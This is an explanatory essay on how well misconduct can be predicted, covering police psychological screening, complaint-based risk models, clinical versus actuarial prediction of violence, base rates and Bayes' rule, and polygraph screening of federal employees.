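Police departments screen recruits more thoroughly than shops screen job applicants, using a clinical inventory and an interview with a psychologist. But there is less evidence that these evaluations predict misconduct than there is for integrity tests. Most of the studies follow a few hundred officers or fewer, and the evaluations were particularly poor at predicting excessive force.

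### What an evaluation involves

A recruit usually must pass a civil service exam, a fitness test and a first background review before the department makes a conditional job offer. The psychological evaluation comes after the offer because US disability law doesn't let employers give medical examinations, including clinical inventories, any earlier. The recruit fills in questionnaires, and the psychologist reads the scores alongside the background file, interviews the recruit and gives the department a suitability rating.

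California has the most detailed rules, and other states often copy them. Its Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST) requires at least two questionnaires, one for mental disorder and one for normal personality. The psychologist assesses the recruit on ten dimensions, such as integrity, teamwork and impulse control. *Predicting Postprobationary Job Performance of Police Officers Using CPI and MMPI–2–RF Test* (Roberts, Tarescavage and colleagues, 2018) cites a national survey in which 72 percent of police departments, and 98 percent of those serving at least 25,000 people, required a psychological evaluation.

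The usual clinical inventory is a version of the MMPI. The MMPI-2-RF, published in 2008, has 338 true-or-false items and 51 scales. Nine of the scales check for careless, exaggerated or implausibly virtuous answers, and most of the others measure problems such as anxiety, cynicism and aggression. The MMPI-3 followed in 2020. Some psychologists use the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI) instead of an MMPI. The most common inventory for normal personality is the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), which has scales for traits like self-control, tolerance and dominance.

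Some evidence supports giving candidates two questionnaires. *Incremental Validity of the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire in the Preemployment Assessment* (2022) examined 1,687 police candidates, 397 of whom later became officers. Adding a test of normal personality to the MMPI-2-RF improved the prediction of 17 of 19 variables. These included the psychologists' own suitability ratings as well as problems after hiring, so the improvement was partly in predicting psychologists' judgments.

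### What the studies found

One of the more encouraging studies, by Sellbom, Fischler and Ben-Porath (2007), followed 291 male officers. According to Roberts and colleagues, the study's statistically significant correlations between the newer MMPI scales and later problems ranged from 0.15 to 0.29. These problems included citizen complaints, internal affairs complaints and forced departures. Even a small correlation can matter when the outcome is uncommon. The cynicism scale had a correlation of 0.15 with citizen complaints, yet officers with high scores were three times as likely to receive one.

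Caillouet, Boccaccini and colleagues (2010), in *Predictive Validity of the MMPI-2 PSY-5 Scales and Facets*, compared 436 officers who still had their jobs with 164 whose agencies had forced them out. Several MMPI-2 scales weakly or moderately predicted which officers were forced out, but the scales were "not especially useful" for predicting misconduct on the job. An agency may force someone out for incompetence rather than misconduct. The scales often predicted outcomes only for officers who had not tried too hard to make a good impression on the test.

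Two smaller studies used supervisors' ratings. In *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2-Restructured Form (MMPI-2-RF) Predictors*, Tarescavage and colleagues compared the test scores of 136 male recruits with ratings from their probationary period and reported moderate to strong associations after correcting for range restriction. Roberts and colleagues studied 143 male officers at a large West Coast department, using supervisors' ratings from 1991. Their strongest uncorrected MMPI correlation was 0.36, between aggressiveness and poor relations with citizens.

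Roberts and colleagues compared 33 MMPI scales with at least 18 kinds of rating, which makes nearly 600 correlations. Chance alone would make about 30 of them look significant, and the study lists fewer than 40 significant correlations. The aggressiveness scale predicted several kinds of trouble with other people, so the results aren't purely random, but many of the individual findings could easily disappear in another department.

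None of the MMPI scales correlated significantly with excessive force. Some CPI scales did, but officers whom supervisors criticized for unnecessary force had scored higher, not lower, on dominance, well-being and leadership potential. Supervisors reported a problem with force for 6 of the 14 officers with the highest leadership scores, compared with 18 of the other 128.

A much larger study, *Identification of a Pre-Employment Psychological Evaluation Marker for Predicting Police Candidates* (Borgogna, Aita and colleagues, 2023), also found a risk among people whose test results looked healthy. It examined 12,616 MMPI-2 profiles of candidates, of whom 481 later received an excessive-force complaint and 152 a complaint about racial conduct. Those most at risk had either admitted to unusually few odd thoughts and symptoms or answered defensively, as people do when they want to seem well adjusted.

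These markers had poor specificity, meaning that they flagged many officers who never received such a complaint. Defensive answering by most recruits seems a more likely cause than the low base rate that Borgogna and colleagues suspect, since a low base rate doesn't by itself reduce specificity. The markers include a score of 55 or more on a scale where the general public averages 50. The officers in Roberts and colleagues' sample averaged 64 on the later version of that scale, so a threshold of 55 would probably flag most of them.

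An older review suggests that asking about behavior improves prediction. *Pre-employment Psychological Testing of Police Officers* (Simmers, Bowers and Ruiz, 2003) pooled 18 studies from 1980 to 2000 and found modest correlations between test results and officers' later performance. The Inwald Personality Inventory, which was designed for police work and covers patterns of behavior as well as personality, predicted performance significantly better than the MMPI.

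The police studies support much the same conclusion as the integrity-test studies on the first disputed point, whether a test predicts conduct well enough to rely on. The better scales add some information to a hiring decision, but no study comes close to showing that an officer with a good profile is safe.

### Why the true figure is hard to know

Range restriction is severe in police work because it happens at several stages. Departments drop some applicants before the evaluation and others because of it, and some of the officers they hire leave before anyone rates them. Roberts and colleagues illustrate the usual correction with a correlation of 0.23 between disordered thinking and abuse of sick leave. Officers' scores on the disordered thinking scale varied only about two-thirds as much as the general public's, and adjusting for this raised the correlation to 0.33. In Sellbom's study,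 the same method raised the range of correlations from 0.15–0.29 to 0.22–0.60.

Those corrected figures estimate how well the test would work if a department chose its officers from the general public. In practice, the psychologist sees only people who want to be police officers and have already passed several checks, and their scores probably vary less than the public's. The right figure for screening these applicants is therefore likely to be between the raw and corrected ones. The corrections can also produce impossible figures. One corrected correlation in Roberts and colleagues' results is 1.24, above the maximum of 1.

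It is also hard to know who misbehaved. Roberts and colleagues had unusually careful ratings. The department trained its supervisors in person, used only those who knew an officer's work well, and promised that the results would not affect anyone's career. Yet when two or more supervisors rated the same officer, they showed almost no agreement about theft, unethical behavior, illegal drug abuse or discrimination, and the researchers dropped those ratings. The remaining ratings included driving skill, written communication and general appearance, which matter to a police chief but have little to do with abuse of power.

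Better ratings of theft might show that the tests work well, or that they don't work at all. Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the tests. Ben-Porath, who worked on both Sellbom's study and Roberts and colleagues', receives royalties from the MMPI-2-RF, and two other members of the Roberts team co-own the company that sells the CPI police report. They disclosed these interests, but independent studies would be more convincing, as they would be for integrity tests.

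### The case for lower cutoffs

Test developers argue that departments are using the scores badly. Psychologists normally treat an MMPI scale score of 65 as the sign of a clinical problem. Few police recruits score that high, partly because they are a healthier group and partly because they want the job. A lower score, which would be unremarkable in a hospital patient, may therefore be a warning sign in a recruit.

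Roberts and colleagues found that cutoffs of 55 and 60 were the most useful. Supervisors rated 5 of the 15 officers who scored at least 55 on the aggression scale as unreliable, compared with 12 of the other 128. Tarescavage and colleagues' sample scored so low that cutoffs of 45 and 50 worked, but at those cutoffs an average member of the public would count as a doubtful recruit.

The argument makes sense, but lower cutoffs also reject satisfactory officers. A department that used a cutoff of 55 on the aggression score would have rejected ten satisfactory officers along with five unreliable ones, and it would still have hired the other 12 unreliable officers. The cutoffs may also predict less well than they appear to, because Roberts and colleagues tried up to five for each MMPI scale on the same small group of officers. Borgogna and colleagues had enough data to choose cutoffs with half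 their sample and check them on the other half, where they predicted less well.

### Judging officers by their record

Once an officer has worked for a while, a department can look at their actual conduct. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, used Chicago police records from 2010 to 2018 to train a statistical model on each officer's complaints, uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. The model estimated the officer's risk of misconduct over the next two years.

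When comparing a random officer who later had a sustained complaint of on-duty misconduct with a random officer who didn't, the model rated the first as riskier 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For off-duty misconduct, such as domestic violence, the figure was 68 percent. The 1 percent of officers it rated riskiest, about 120 people each year, were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have a sustained on-duty complaint, but only about 15 of those 120 would have one in the next two years.

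The severity of past incidents added little to the prediction. A simple count of complaints over the previous two years predicted on-duty misconduct nearly as well as the full model, and even complaints that investigators had not upheld helped predict it. The American Economic Association describes a similar finding by Rozema and Schanzenbach. More than half of the allegations against Chicago officers were dropped because the complainant would not sign a sworn statement, yet those allegations predicted later misconduct just as well as the others.

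Complaints are an imperfect record, and a model might learn which officers have the influence to get complaints dismissed. Stoddard and colleagues tested this using a change in 2017, when Chicago began upholding many more complaints, probably because of body cameras and a reformed investigating agency. A model trained only on the earlier records still identified high-risk officers, but it missed a group who later committed misconduct at a rate of 22 percent, compared with an average of 2.9 percent.

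None of these studies compares test scores and complaint histories for the same officers, so they don't measure exactly how much better the histories predict misconduct. Complaint histories have the advantage of recording the kind of behavior the department wants to predict, but they are useful only after members of the public have had reason to complain.

Identifying risky officers doesn't necessarily prevent much misconduct either. In *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) ranked Chicago officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by complaints during their first 18 months, then simulated replacing the worst 10 percent with officers from the middle of the ranking. In the simulation, complaints about use of force over the next ten years fell by only 6 percent.

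Most of the apparent concentration of force complaints among a few Chicago officers was due to chance, which is surprising given how often people blame police violence on a few bad apples. In the city's records for 2012 to 2017, the top 2 percent of officers accounted for 26 percent of force complaints. But when complaints are rare, a few officers will always account for a large share. If a city of 1,000 officers has five complaints, each against a different person, then 0.5 percent of the force accounts for all of them. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned Chicago's complaints at random in a simulation, the top 2 percent still received 18 percent.

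The simulation leaves out deterrence. Officers who see colleagues lose their jobs over complaints may behave better, and Chalfin and Kaplan think early warning systems should aim for that. Stoddard and colleagues are more hopeful about prediction because they would use it to choose officers for training, which is cheaper than dismissal and does less harm to an officer flagged by mistake. But they agree that most misconduct comes from officers outside the highest-risk group. The 5 percent of officers with the highest predicted risk included only 22 percent of those who later had a sustained on-duty complaint.

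### The Alameda County deputies

On September 7, 2022, an off-duty sheriff's deputy named Devin Williams shot and killed Benison and Maria Tran in their home in Dublin, California. KTVU's *Alameda County pays $36M following murder of Dublin couple by deputy* reports that Williams had received a "Not Suited" rating on his psychological exam before the Alameda County Sheriff's Office hired him in 2021. A jury convicted him of both murders in 2024. In May 2026 the county approved a $36 million settlement, according to *Alameda County Agrees to $36 Million Wrongful Death Settlement* (2026), an announcement by the Tran family's lawyers, Dolan Law Firm.

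After the murders, the sheriff's office audited its hiring back to 2016 and found 47 more deputies with the same D rating, or 5 percent of the sworn force. KTVU's *47 Alameda County sheriff's deputies deemed unsuitable 'did nothing wrong'* reports that Sheriff Gregory Ahern took away their guns and arrest powers but kept them on full pay. Thirty of them had been working in the county jail.

Ahern said that POST had told his office years earlier that it could hire people with a D. The county's lawyers looked into this and found it was wrong, as Pleasanton Weekly's *47 sheriffs deputies moved to desk jobs after audit finds they failed* (2022) reported. A sheriff's spokesman told NBC Washington that POST had audited the office's background files every year and never objected. POST's spokeswoman disputed Ahern's claim and said she had never heard of the grading system. Neither the office nor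 the state had acted on the rating in more than six years.

The sheriff's office hired Williams even though he had failed his evaluation. A better test would have made no difference to an employer that was ready to hire people who failed. His conduct was also evidence against him, because he had not completed his probationary period with the police in Stockton, another California city. According to the law enforcement news site Police1, the family's lawsuit also alleges that deputies altered the report of an emergency call made a month before the murders to leave out his name.

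One correct warning doesn't show that the rating was accurate in general. A captain wrote in a memo that the 47 deputies had done nothing wrong and praised their "great work". Fernandez reports in *Nearly all the Alameda County sheriff's deputies deemed 'unsuitable' back on job* that nearly all of them returned to duty after the sheriff's office had them examined again. The office told ABC7 News that immaturity caused the original low scores and that it expected scores to rise with years of service.

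That may be true for some of them. But people picked out for a bad score tend to do better the next time anyway, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. The deputies also knew what was at stake in the second exam, and their employer openly hoped they would pass. So we can't tell from the new results whether the first psychologists were too harsh or the later ones too lenient.

The sheriff's office had accidentally hired 47 deputies who failed the screening, something police forces deliberately avoid. Comparing their complaint records with those of colleagues who passed would be a better test of the original ratings than the second exam was.

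## Do experts or formulas better predict dangerous behavior?

Formulas usually predict dangerous behavior better than experts who rely on their own judgment, though the advantage is modest. A police psychologist's suitability rating is a clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information and reaches a conclusion. An actuarial prediction comes from a fixed statistical rule, like the model that ranked Chicago officers by their records.

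### Meehl's argument

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared expert judgment with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked how best to combine information, regardless of who had collected it. A formula can use an expert's impressions as well as test scores. In one early study of psychiatric patients, an equation used ratings about as vague as those psychiatrists make every day, yet it predicted the results of shock therapy much better than the hospital staff did. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, because staff also judged, at a meeting, how well the therapy had worked.

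Meehl and later writers gave several reasons why a fixed rule tends to predict better than an expert. The rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas an expert may take an old arrest more seriously on one day than on another. Its weights are based on outcomes in earlier cases, while an expert often has to guess how much each fact matters. Experts also get poor feedback. A psychiatrist who keeps a patient locked up, for example, never learns whether that patient would have hurt anyone. And a gruesome detail in a file can easily sway an expert more than the patient's age, even if age is the better predictor.

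Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes override a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the movies tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is a good reason to override the equation because it is too rare to have affected the equation and its effect on moviegoing is obvious. A psychiatrist's feeling that a patient has begun to improve is a much weaker reason. Experts who override the equation whenever a case seems special will do so too often and lose the accuracy it gave them.

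In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers' forecasts had almost no relation to what parolees later did, according to *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993). A simple equation predicted their behavior better, but still weakly.

### The size of the advantage

Meehl had only about 20 comparisons in 1954. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 percent, with little difference in the rest. Meehl later said, in a passage quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5 percent of the studies favored the expert, which slightly understates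 how often experts did better.

More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from a clinical interview, which raises doubts about the interviews that police departments require.

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies from 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than the practitioners. They were 17 percent more accurate at predicting violent or criminal behavior, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

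Formulas also predict better than expert judgment in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), compared employers and colleges that used a formula to combine applicants' scores with those that relied on someone's overall judgment. Judgment was consistently less accurate, even when the judges knew the job and the organization. Using a formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50 percent. People seem to be good at collecting information about applicants but worse at combining it.

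A police department acts on a psychologist's overall rating rather than the separate test scales, so the psychologist may lose some of an already weak signal in forming that rating.

### Psychiatrists' forecasts of violence

A court ruling unintentionally created the best-known test of psychiatrists' forecasts of dangerous behavior. New York State had kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for the criminally insane after his sentence ended. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied him equal protection of the law, and the state had to move 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary psychiatric hospitals. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years. Only about 20 percent assaulted anyone, and the state judged about 3 percent dangerous enough to send back to a secure hospital.

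The court order provided rare follow-up data on people who would otherwise have stayed locked up, but the result is weaker evidence against psychiatrists' predictions than it seems. Many of the patients were middle-aged by then, and officials had often kept them in secure hospitals because of their legal category, without carefully predicting how dangerous each person was.

John Monahan reviewed this and similar research in 1981 and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one in three predictions that a patient with a violent past would be violent again over the next several years. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* recounts that these false positives did much to discredit clinical forecasts of dangerousness.

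Texas executed Thomas Barefoot in 1984 for killing a police officer. Under state law, a jury could impose the death penalty only if it found that the defendant would probably commit more violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined Barefoot testified that he would, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong two times out of three. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the majority replied that the association had not claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". It allowed the testimony because lawyers could challenge it and a jury could decide what it was worth.

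The Court was right that a forecast can be wrong most of the time and still contain information. If one person in ten will be violent, a method that picks out a group in which one in three will be violent does much better than chance. But that doesn't justify telling a jury that someone is certain to be violent.

Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner published a more careful study in 1993. They worked in a psychiatric emergency department in Pittsburgh and matched 357 patients whom the staff expected to be violent with 357 whom they did not. For six months they interviewed the patients and people who knew them, because official records miss a lot of violence. Of the patients expected to be violent, 53 percent became violent, compared with 36 percent of the others. The staff therefore had some ability to predict violence among men, but their predictions about women were no better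 than chance.

### How an actuarial tool works

In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) tested and rebuilt FoVOx, a Swedish tool for estimating whether patients leaving forensic psychiatric care will commit another violent crime. Courts order such care for offenders with severe mental disorders. For the new version, they collected hospital and court records on 906 patients discharged between 2008 and 2023, of whom 172 later committed a violent offense that led to a conviction.

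The researchers began with six factors that earlier work had linked to violence: age, sex, previous violent crime, schizophrenia and similar disorders, alcohol use disorder, and drug use disorder. They then added others, such as personality disorders, if they improved the prediction enough to meet a set statistical standard.

The model weights each factor. A history of violence multiplies the predicted rate of violent reoffending by 3.9, and treatment with clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, multiplies it by 0.3. A patient with both has about 1.2 times the predicted rate of an otherwise identical patient with neither. The model converts the combined weights into a percentage chance of a violent offense within 12 or 24 months. Clinicians can use the original version without special training by filling in a 12-item online form.

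A factor belongs in an actuarial tool if it predicts violence, whether or not anyone can explain why. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* compares this approach, which can produce odd results, to insurance. In the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which researchers developed with men from a maximum-security hospital in Ontario, a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the risk score, and so does having killed the victim rather than leaving them unhurt. Among those men, offenders with either factor were less likely to be violent again.

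Tools nearly always perform less well on new people. In its original sample, FoVOx ranked a patient who later reoffended above one who didn't about 77 percent of the time; the Chicago police model scored 75 percent on the same measure for on-duty misconduct. When Sivak and colleagues tried the original FoVOx on 767 patients discharged more recently, its score fell to 69 percent for the first 12 months and 71 percent for the first 24. The new version again reached 77 percent, but only on the patients used to build it.

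A hospital also has to decide what level of risk is too high. The table shows how the original tool performed on the newer patients at two cutoffs.

| Predicted risk that triggers a flag | Period | Reoffenders flagged | Others cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 months | 70% | 57% |
| 5% | 24 months | 90% | 35% |
| 20% | 12 months | 2% | 99% |
| 20% | 24 months | 22% | 93% |

Over 24 months, the lower cutoff flags nearly everyone who will reoffend, but also about two-thirds of the people who won't. The higher cutoff misses more than three-quarters of the reoffenders. Because most patients had a low predicted risk, much of the violence came from people the tool had correctly rated as unlikely to commit it.

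### How accurate the tools are

A 2012 review in the *BMJ* by Seena Fazel and colleagues combined results for 24,827 people from 13 countries. The National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports that about 24 percent of them offended again over an average of 50 months. Of the people whom violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41 percent committed a violent offense. For tools that predict sexual offenses, the figure was 23 percent. But 91 percent of those whom the violence tools rated as low risk did not commit a violent offense.

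The tools do separate people by risk, since 41 percent of the people they flagged offended, compared with 9 percent of those they cleared. If a hospital flagged patients at random, the flagged patients would offend at the same rate as the whole group, which must be between those two figures. Medical Xpress (2012) was therefore misleading when it described the tools as performing at around chance level in identifying risky people. The 41 percent is close to a coin toss, but it should be compared with the whole group's rate. The tools do wrongly flag more people than they rightly flag, and that proportion gets worse as the behavior gets rarer.

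On this measure, progress since the 1970s looks disappointing. Psychiatrists were right about one in three of the people they called dangerous, and modern tools for assessing violence risk are right about two in five of the people they flag. The comparison is rough because the older studies covered different patients over different periods, but it is a reason to doubt that statistical tools have solved the problem.

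A fairer comparison tests experts and tools on similar people. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues pointed out that none of the earlier systematic reviews they examined had compared tools directly with unaided judgment, and that 89 percent of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Many of these studies had used legal or administrative decisions in place of experts' forecasts, a problem that also affects the Baxstrom research.

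The review *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided experts, even after the researchers allowed for weak studies. According to *Bilaga 2 Inkluderade systematiska översikter* (2025), a summary by SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses medical methods, actuarial tools rated a violent person as riskier than a nonviolent one 69 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for experts on their own. So Meehl was right about violence too, but the tools were only seven percentage points better than the experts and still far from perfect.

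Even 69 percent may be a little high. Palo Alto University cites a 2013 review in which studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed the conflict of interest.

### Applying a group's rate to one person

Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued in 2007 that even if 40 of 100 people with a certain score reoffended, nobody can say with useful precision how likely the next person with that score is to reoffend. They reanalyzed the data behind the VRAG and Static-99, a tool for assessing sex offenders, and calculated margins of error for groups and for individuals.

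The margin of error in a percentage depends on the number of people studied. If 40 of 100 people reoffend, a standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 50 percent. To get a margin for one person, Hart and his co-authors replaced the 100 in the formula with 1, which widened the interval to roughly 4 to 92 percent. They concluded that individual estimates were virtually meaningless and that people should use the tools with great caution or not at all.

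Critics replied that the calculation makes no sense because the sample size in the formula measures how much evidence there is about the rate, and that evidence still comes from 100 people when someone applies the result to the next one. One person also can't reoffend 40 percent of the time, because they either reoffend or don't. The VRAG's developers added that Hart and his colleagues accepted that actuarial tools were more valid than other methods, so abandoning the tools would mean more victims, more people locked up needlessly, or both.

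Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, stressed that precision in individual cases matters most because these tools affect life-and-death decisions about individuals. That is a fair concern, but the critics have the stronger mathematical argument. Meehl had defended using group rates for individual decisions in 1954, and expert opinion doesn't avoid the problem. A psychiatrist who calls a patient dangerous is also generalizing from other patients, without stating how many there were or what happened to them.

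Part of the worry remains, because the group used to calculate a risk may differ from the people being assessed. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found that tools can rank people by risk, but that rates of violence among "high-risk" patients vary substantially between samples. A hospital elsewhere can infer little about its own patients from a 40 percent rate in a Canadian hospital unless it knows how common violence is among its own patients. Someone with a high score is probably riskier than someone with a low one, but the percentage attached to that score may be badly wrong.

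### Giving the expert a checklist

Many psychologists now prefer a compromise called structured professional judgment. An expert rates a person on a list of risk factors supported by research, considers how each factor applies to that person, and decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high, without a fixed cutoff. The HCR-20, a widely used example, covers a patient's history, current condition and future circumstances.

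This approach seems to predict about as well as a formula. In SBU's summary, structured judgment tools score 70 percent on the ranking measure and actuarial tools score 69 percent. One explanation is that much of the advantage over unaided experts comes from making everyone consider the same relevant facts. But the main finding of the review by Viljoen and colleagues concerns the tools' total scores, which are sums of the experts' ratings rather than their final judgments. A 2008 survey of 113 studies, described by Palo Alto University, provides better evidence for those final judgments. It found that they predicted about as well as actuarial tools did.

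Most of a risk assessment tool's accuracy may come from the patient's history. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed tools for patients leaving secure hospitals. SBU reports from that review that the full HCR-20 scored 69 percent and its ten history items alone scored 72 percent. Only three studies tested the history items separately, so the difference may be due to chance, but it fits the Chicago finding about simple complaint counts.

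A checklist is more useful than a formula for suggesting what might make someone violent and what staff could do about it, such as treating an addiction or arranging supervision. But it also gives experts more room for their own biases, as *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk* notes. For an employer who intends to keep watching someone after hiring them, the benefit of knowing what to watch for may outweigh that drawback.

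### The need for past cases

Building a formula requires many past cases with known outcomes, from people similar to those it will be used to assess. Sivak and colleagues aimed for about ten violent reoffenses per factor considered, a common guideline. An agency considering 15 factors to predict espionage would therefore need around 150 detected spies, along with the same information about colleagues who never spied. No agency is likely to have that many from a workforce like its current one, and it would wrongly count the spies it never caught among the non-spies.

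Even a tool built on plenty of data needs adjusting for a new population. The Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool uses 16 facts about a patient to estimate their percentage risk of violence within a year. *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)* describes how researchers had to recalibrate it with British data before early psychosis services tried it.

Tools for assessing the risk of violent extremism lack the cases needed to test them well. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a 2025 review, found only one tool, the TRAP-18, with any studies of whether it predicts attacks. All six studies examined people whose outcomes the researchers already knew, often using public sources, and none showed that the tool could predict anything. One compared people who had carried out attacks with people whose attacks were stopped.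 Both groups intended to attack, so the comparison partly measures how effective the police were.

This evidence bears on the first disputed point, how well a test must predict behavior. Testing AI models in simulated jobs could supply plenty of cases for building a formula, but those cases would only show how the models behave in simulations. A psychiatrist's assessment of a language model is a clinical prediction, and such assessments will have no track record until someone compares them with what the models later do.

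## Can an accurate test find rare offenders?

Suppose an intelligence agency overcame the shortage of past cases and built a test for future spies better than any tool described so far. Nearly everyone it flagged would still be innocent, because spies are so rare.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied it to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Antecedent probability means the base rate.

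Imagine an agency with 100,000 staff, 10 of whom will betray its trust. It gives everyone a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

| | Will betray the agency | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 8 | 5,000 | 5,008 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 94,990 | 94,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only 8 of the 5,008 people who fail are offenders, so the positive predictive value is 0.16 percent. If p is the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the general formula is:

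Positive predictive value = (Se × p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

A similar formula gives the risk that remains after a pass:

Risk after a pass = [(1 − Se) × p] / [(1 − Se) × p + Sp × (1 − p)]

In this agency, passing the test lowers a person's risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 47,500. That is a drop of nearly four-fifths, but the agency already knew that 99.99 percent of its staff were loyal, and the figure for those who passed is only slightly higher, at 99.998 percent.

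Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. By that standard, this test makes the agency's decisions less accurate. The agency would be right about 99,990 people if it trusted everyone without testing them, but it is right about only 94,998 with the test. This count, however, treats missing a spy as no worse than suspecting an innocent person. An agency with plenty of spare applicants might accept turning away 5,000 of them to keep out eight spies, though it could hardly dismiss 5,000 experienced staff to do the same.

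Improving the test helps less than one might expect. For even half of the flagged people to be offenders, the test could wrongly flag only eight of the 99,990 loyal staff, which would require a specificity of about 99.992 percent.

### The 2003 polygraph review

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers yes-or-no questions, and an examiner uses changes in these readings to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy began screening staff with it in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Congress then asked for a scientific review, as Fienberg and Stern (2005) recount in *In Search of the Magic Lasso*. The result was the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

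The review estimated accuracy from 57 studies. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four followed the incident with general questions like those agencies ask in screening. The committee concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies about a specific incident from the truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the person hasn't trained to beat them. It expected lower accuracy in screening, where questions can be ambiguous. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but people may disagree about what counts as ever having revealed classified information. Truthful people can also have the same physical reactions as liars because they fear the examiner won't believe them.

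The National Research Council considered a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed that the test would rate a random liar as more deceptive than a random truthful person 90 percent of the time. The Chicago police model scored 75 percent on the same measure, and the committee thought 90 percent was more than a polygraph could achieve. The examiner can set a low threshold for flagging people, which catches most spies, or a high one, which avoids flagging most loyal employees.

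| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Risk after a pass (1 in 1,000 before) | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

At the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Real programs seemed to use friendly thresholds. Of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs that the Department of Defense reported in 2001, only 3 percent produced significant reactions or substantive information. Even so, the National Research Council found that officials widely believed passing the test clears someone of suspicion.

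The same test can be useful in a criminal investigation. In the committee's example, a weaker test catches half of all liars. Someone who fails it has an 81 percent chance of being guilty if half of the suspects are guilty, but a 0.4 percent chance in a workforce with one offender per 1,000 people. The committee therefore judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use" in screening federal employees.

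Supporters think the polygraph is more accurate than that. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites 80 research projects that found accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. Most of those projects also concerned specific incidents. But even if the polygraph were right about 98 percent of spies and 98 percent of loyal staff, testing the 100,000 people in the first example would flag about 2,000 innocent people along with the 10 spies.

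### Deterrence and admissions

Agencies reply that a polygraph doesn't have to detect lies well to be worth using, because it deters spies and prompts people to confess. Kyle McSlarrow, then deputy secretary of energy, made a version of this case in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). He said that federal agencies had used screening polygraphs to catch applicants whom foreign governments had told to apply. He accepted that the polygraph would certainly miss some spies, but pointed out that background checks do too, and he wanted to use several imperfect tools together. He also proposed cutting the number of people subject to mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

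The argument about admissions is the stronger of the two. If an applicant confesses to working for a foreign government, the agency has caught a spy, even if the polygraph is inaccurate. But the confession isn't evidence that the polygraph can detect lies, since a worthless device might draw confessions equally well if people believed in it. The National Research Council could not tell whether agencies were benefiting from the polygraph's accuracy or only from its reputation. It also found no study that measured what the polygraph added to background investigations and other checks.

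Many admissions aren't about spying. O'Neill (2026) oversaw vetting during a 27-year career at the CIA. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, he describes strong applicants who volunteered minor security infractions or casual drug use from decades earlier after an examiner hinted at a problem. A large number of admissions could therefore include very few serious threats.

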